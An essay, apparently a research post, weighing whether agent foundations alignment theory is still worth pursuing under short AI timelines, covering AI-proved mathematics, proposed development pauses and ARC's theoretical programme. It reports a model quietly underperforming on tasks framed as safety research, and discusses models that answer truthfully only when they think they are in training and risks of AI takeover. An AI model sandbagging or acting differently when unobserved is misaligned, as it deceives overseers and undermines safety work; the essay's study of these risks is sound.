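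This defence is hard to reconcile with the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought it unsafe to delegate them to AI systems. If people cannot yet tell whether an AI system shares their goals, they have reason to worry about letting it write the theory they would use to find out. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the AI assistant would itself be misaligned and untrustworthy. There is already some evidence for this concern. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this. The problem is more serious for definitions and advice than for proofs, which a computer can check regardless of who wrote them.

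Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, accepted that AI might do the work but thought this should change what theorists do now. AI agents will pursue an agenda only if an AI company's leaders choose it or let the agents choose. A theory that those leaders do not respect will probably make little progress. Jurkovic therefore advised theorists to concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help. Jurkovic also advised them to put themselves in a position to supervise AI researchers, and to postpone anything that needs a lot of engineering until engineering takes less effort.

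John Wentworth disagreed that the leaders of AI companies would decide which problems AI works on. He argued that no AI company stays far ahead of the others for long, and that if even one sells access to its models, outsiders can use them on any problem they like. In his view, theorists need to learn how to do research well with AI systems, and the opinions of company leaders hardly matter.

Two other commenters doubted that access would last. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep more of their computing power for themselves once AI could automate research. Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their best models, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks. He added that if progress sped up, a 90-day lead could mean an enormous difference in ability.

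So far, outsiders have still been given access to new models, but they have had to wait. OpenAI produced its ten mathematical results of August 2026 with an internal version of Astra, before releasing the model. By late November, customers could use a later version. A delay of a few months would hardly matter if the deadline were twenty years away, but it would be a large part of the remaining time if the deadline were one year away. Wentworth's reply is therefore weakest on the shortest timelines, where defenders of agent foundations most need it.

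The most direct criticism came from a commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, who guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but he thought writing it took time away from policy and from safety work on existing models. He added that a misguided theory could mislead the AI researchers, so he would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps on methods or how to check results. He also suspected that theorists liked the handover argument because it let them carry on as before.

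The tenfold loss was a rough guess, but the two-step model gives about the same figure, with the chance falling from 38% to 3.7%. A programme can still be the best option after a loss of that size if it was more than ten times better than its rivals before. Agent foundations did not have that advantage in 2017, when Dewey already preferred training AI on human demonstrations and approval. The suspicion about theorists' motives is reasonable, but an argument that suits them can still be correct.

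### Proofs and definitions in 2026

When Nesov wrote his post in April 2025, he had to speculate about what AI could do with an unfinished idea. There is now some evidence from mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), AI has become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems in the few months before the post.

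The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models in November 2026. In the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took the work far beyond what he had done. This is close to what Nesov had in mind, where a person supplies a promising but unfinished approach and AI completes it.

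The comparison has limits, because the Riemann hypothesis was an exact question whose answer a computer could check, as were the ten problems that OpenAI's model solved in August. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI will help agent foundations most where the field already has exact questions.

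Research without exact questions has gone less well. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the units of text that models process) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. These are early attempts and models are improving fast, so these results are better evidence about AI in 2026 than in 2028.

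Agent foundations mostly lacks definitions. Nobody has stated exactly what would count as solving corrigibility, ontology identification or logical counterfactuals, so there is nothing precise to ask an AI system to prove. Logical uncertainty is further along. A researcher could ask an AI system for a more limited reasoner that meets some version of the logical induction criterion and has a known learning speed, though somebody would still have to decide which version is worth having.

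Fast proofs can still help people find definitions. Sawin and Demski's 2013 proof ruled out one attractive definition, and the ten unplanned properties of the logical induction criterion counted in favour of another. If AI can produce such results in hours, a researcher can propose a definition and learn the same day that it has absurd consequences. The researcher still has to understand the results well enough to recognise which consequences are absurd.

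A proof can be correct without helping people understand why the result is true. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic later cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's round-up at the end of November. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who complains that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer the question at all. This is disappointing, though the theorem is still true. A similar lack of explanation would be a serious problem for agent foundations, because its purpose was to explain why a system can be trusted, and people cannot judge a definition of "corrigible" that they do not understand.

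The two-step model gives a rough estimate of how much AI could help. In that model, the theory's chance of meeting a deadline 3 years off on average was 3.7%. If AI made all the proofs instantaneous but did nothing for the definitions, the chance would rise about fivefold, to 19%. If AI made both steps ten times as fast, it would rise to 50%. Most of that further improvement depends on AI speeding up the definitions, which it had not clearly shown it could do by the end of 2026.

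The timing of the speed-up also matters, and these figures assume that it begins at once. In the one-step model, if the deadline were exactly three years away, the theory would have a 70% chance of meeting it if research went ten times as fast throughout, but only a 38% chance if the speed-up came in the final year.

### Buying time with a halt

A defender can also try to postpone the deadline. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Soares, now MIRI's president, told Kaste that he had spent about ten years trying to figure out how to make AI go well, and that it had been going poorly. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. If the campaign succeeded, slow research would become worth doing again.

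How much a pause would help depends on its length. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China pause AI development together. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the pause as lasting a couple of years. In the one-step model, a two-year pause before the 3-year period starts would raise the theory's chance from 11% to 18%. A four-year pause would raise it to 24%, and a 50% chance would require a pause of more than fourteen years.

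A short pause therefore does little for a slow theory if people have to do all the work, but much more if they can use AI. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a two-year pause raises the chance from 55% to 80%. So Nesov's defence and MIRI's campaign support each other, as long as the models available during the pause are good enough to speed up the research and safe enough to trust with it.

It is unclear whether governments would agree to a pause. Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The public is more sympathetic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. It also cites Soares's account of a meeting in Washington that about six members of Congress dropped in on. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance,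 and public support may not last once a pause starts to affect jobs or competition with China.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects that supporters of delay never explain why going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. It makes an exception for Yudkowsky's idea of waiting until people have found ways to enhance human intelligence. The essay is right that time does not make anyone careful, but delay would clearly help a foundational theory by giving researchers more years to work on it. The objection still applies if no one is doing the research. This puts MIRI in an uncomfortable position, because it is campaigning for time that its former agent foundations team could have used.

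### Theorists who expect only a few years

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with about eight staff, does theoretical work even though it expects very short AI timelines. Its director, Paul Christiano, helped to invent reflective oracles in 2015. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicts much faster AI progress within a year or two and argues that developers should probably slow down now.

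*Returning to ARC*, Christiano's explanation of why he took the job, gives the best answer so far to people who would leave the theory to AI. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The world would then need a new approach, but any delay would probably last months or years, not decades, and he considers even a four-year delay less likely than not. During that time, people would be busy with immediate threats. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looked good but was not, and people might struggle to judge solutions in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to use them. Christiano concludes that AI and extra time would both help, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant.

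Christiano's argument supports Nesov's conclusion for a slightly different reason. Nesov wants people to give AI better directions. Christiano treats human attention as the scarce resource, which implies that people should do the slow thinking while they still have time for it.

ARC plans to explain the behaviour of neural networks by analysing how they work internally. Nobody can yet use such an analysis to predict how often a model will solve a certain kind of maths problem, although the rate is easy to measure by running the model many times. In physics and mathematics, people have nearly always managed to explain such regularities eventually. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, for example, someone can find the reason. ARC hopes to find explanations for neural networks automatically. An explanation could show that a model answers truthfully only when it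 classifies its situation as training, which would let people predict that it will stop doing so once they start using it.

The plan requires that such explanations exist, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its labour obsolete. He thinks its work might, for example, reduce the risk of a takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, is more pessimistic. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* reports that he told *The New York Times* he saw a 50% chance of people losing control of powerful AI within five years, a 22% chance that most people would die as a result, and a 1% chance that ARC would help to prevent the catastrophe.

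Winer already works much as Wentworth recommended. After months of testing his idea on small networks, he came up with a conjecture about simplified networks himself. When he could not prove it, he had ChatGPT state it precisely and then try to prove or disprove it. The model's first answer was that the conjecture was plausibly true, with several pages of unfinished analysis. He had it keep working for more than two hours while he supervised eight other AI agents.

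Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September with Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that it is hiring dozens of theorists and that its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. So at least one major funder, which had doubts about MIRI's theory in 2016, does not think short timelines have made theory worthless.

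The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who advises the institute, gives its rationale in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term. But if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.1% of the world's population is about eight million, but it gives no reason to think that mathematicians can achieve that reduction. It is a good reason to look for projects that might, but a poor basis for choosing between them, because it would justify any project that promised as much.

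Agent foundations researchers could make the same appeal to the stakes, but ARC has two advantages if timelines are short. ARC studies the kind of system that companies are already building, so a partial result might be useful before the theory is complete. Its bet is also specific enough to fail quickly. Christiano thinks that if ARC is wrong, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months, and its researchers could then move to something else. To get support on the same terms, agent foundations researchers would have to name a result they expect within a year and say what they would give up if it did not appear.
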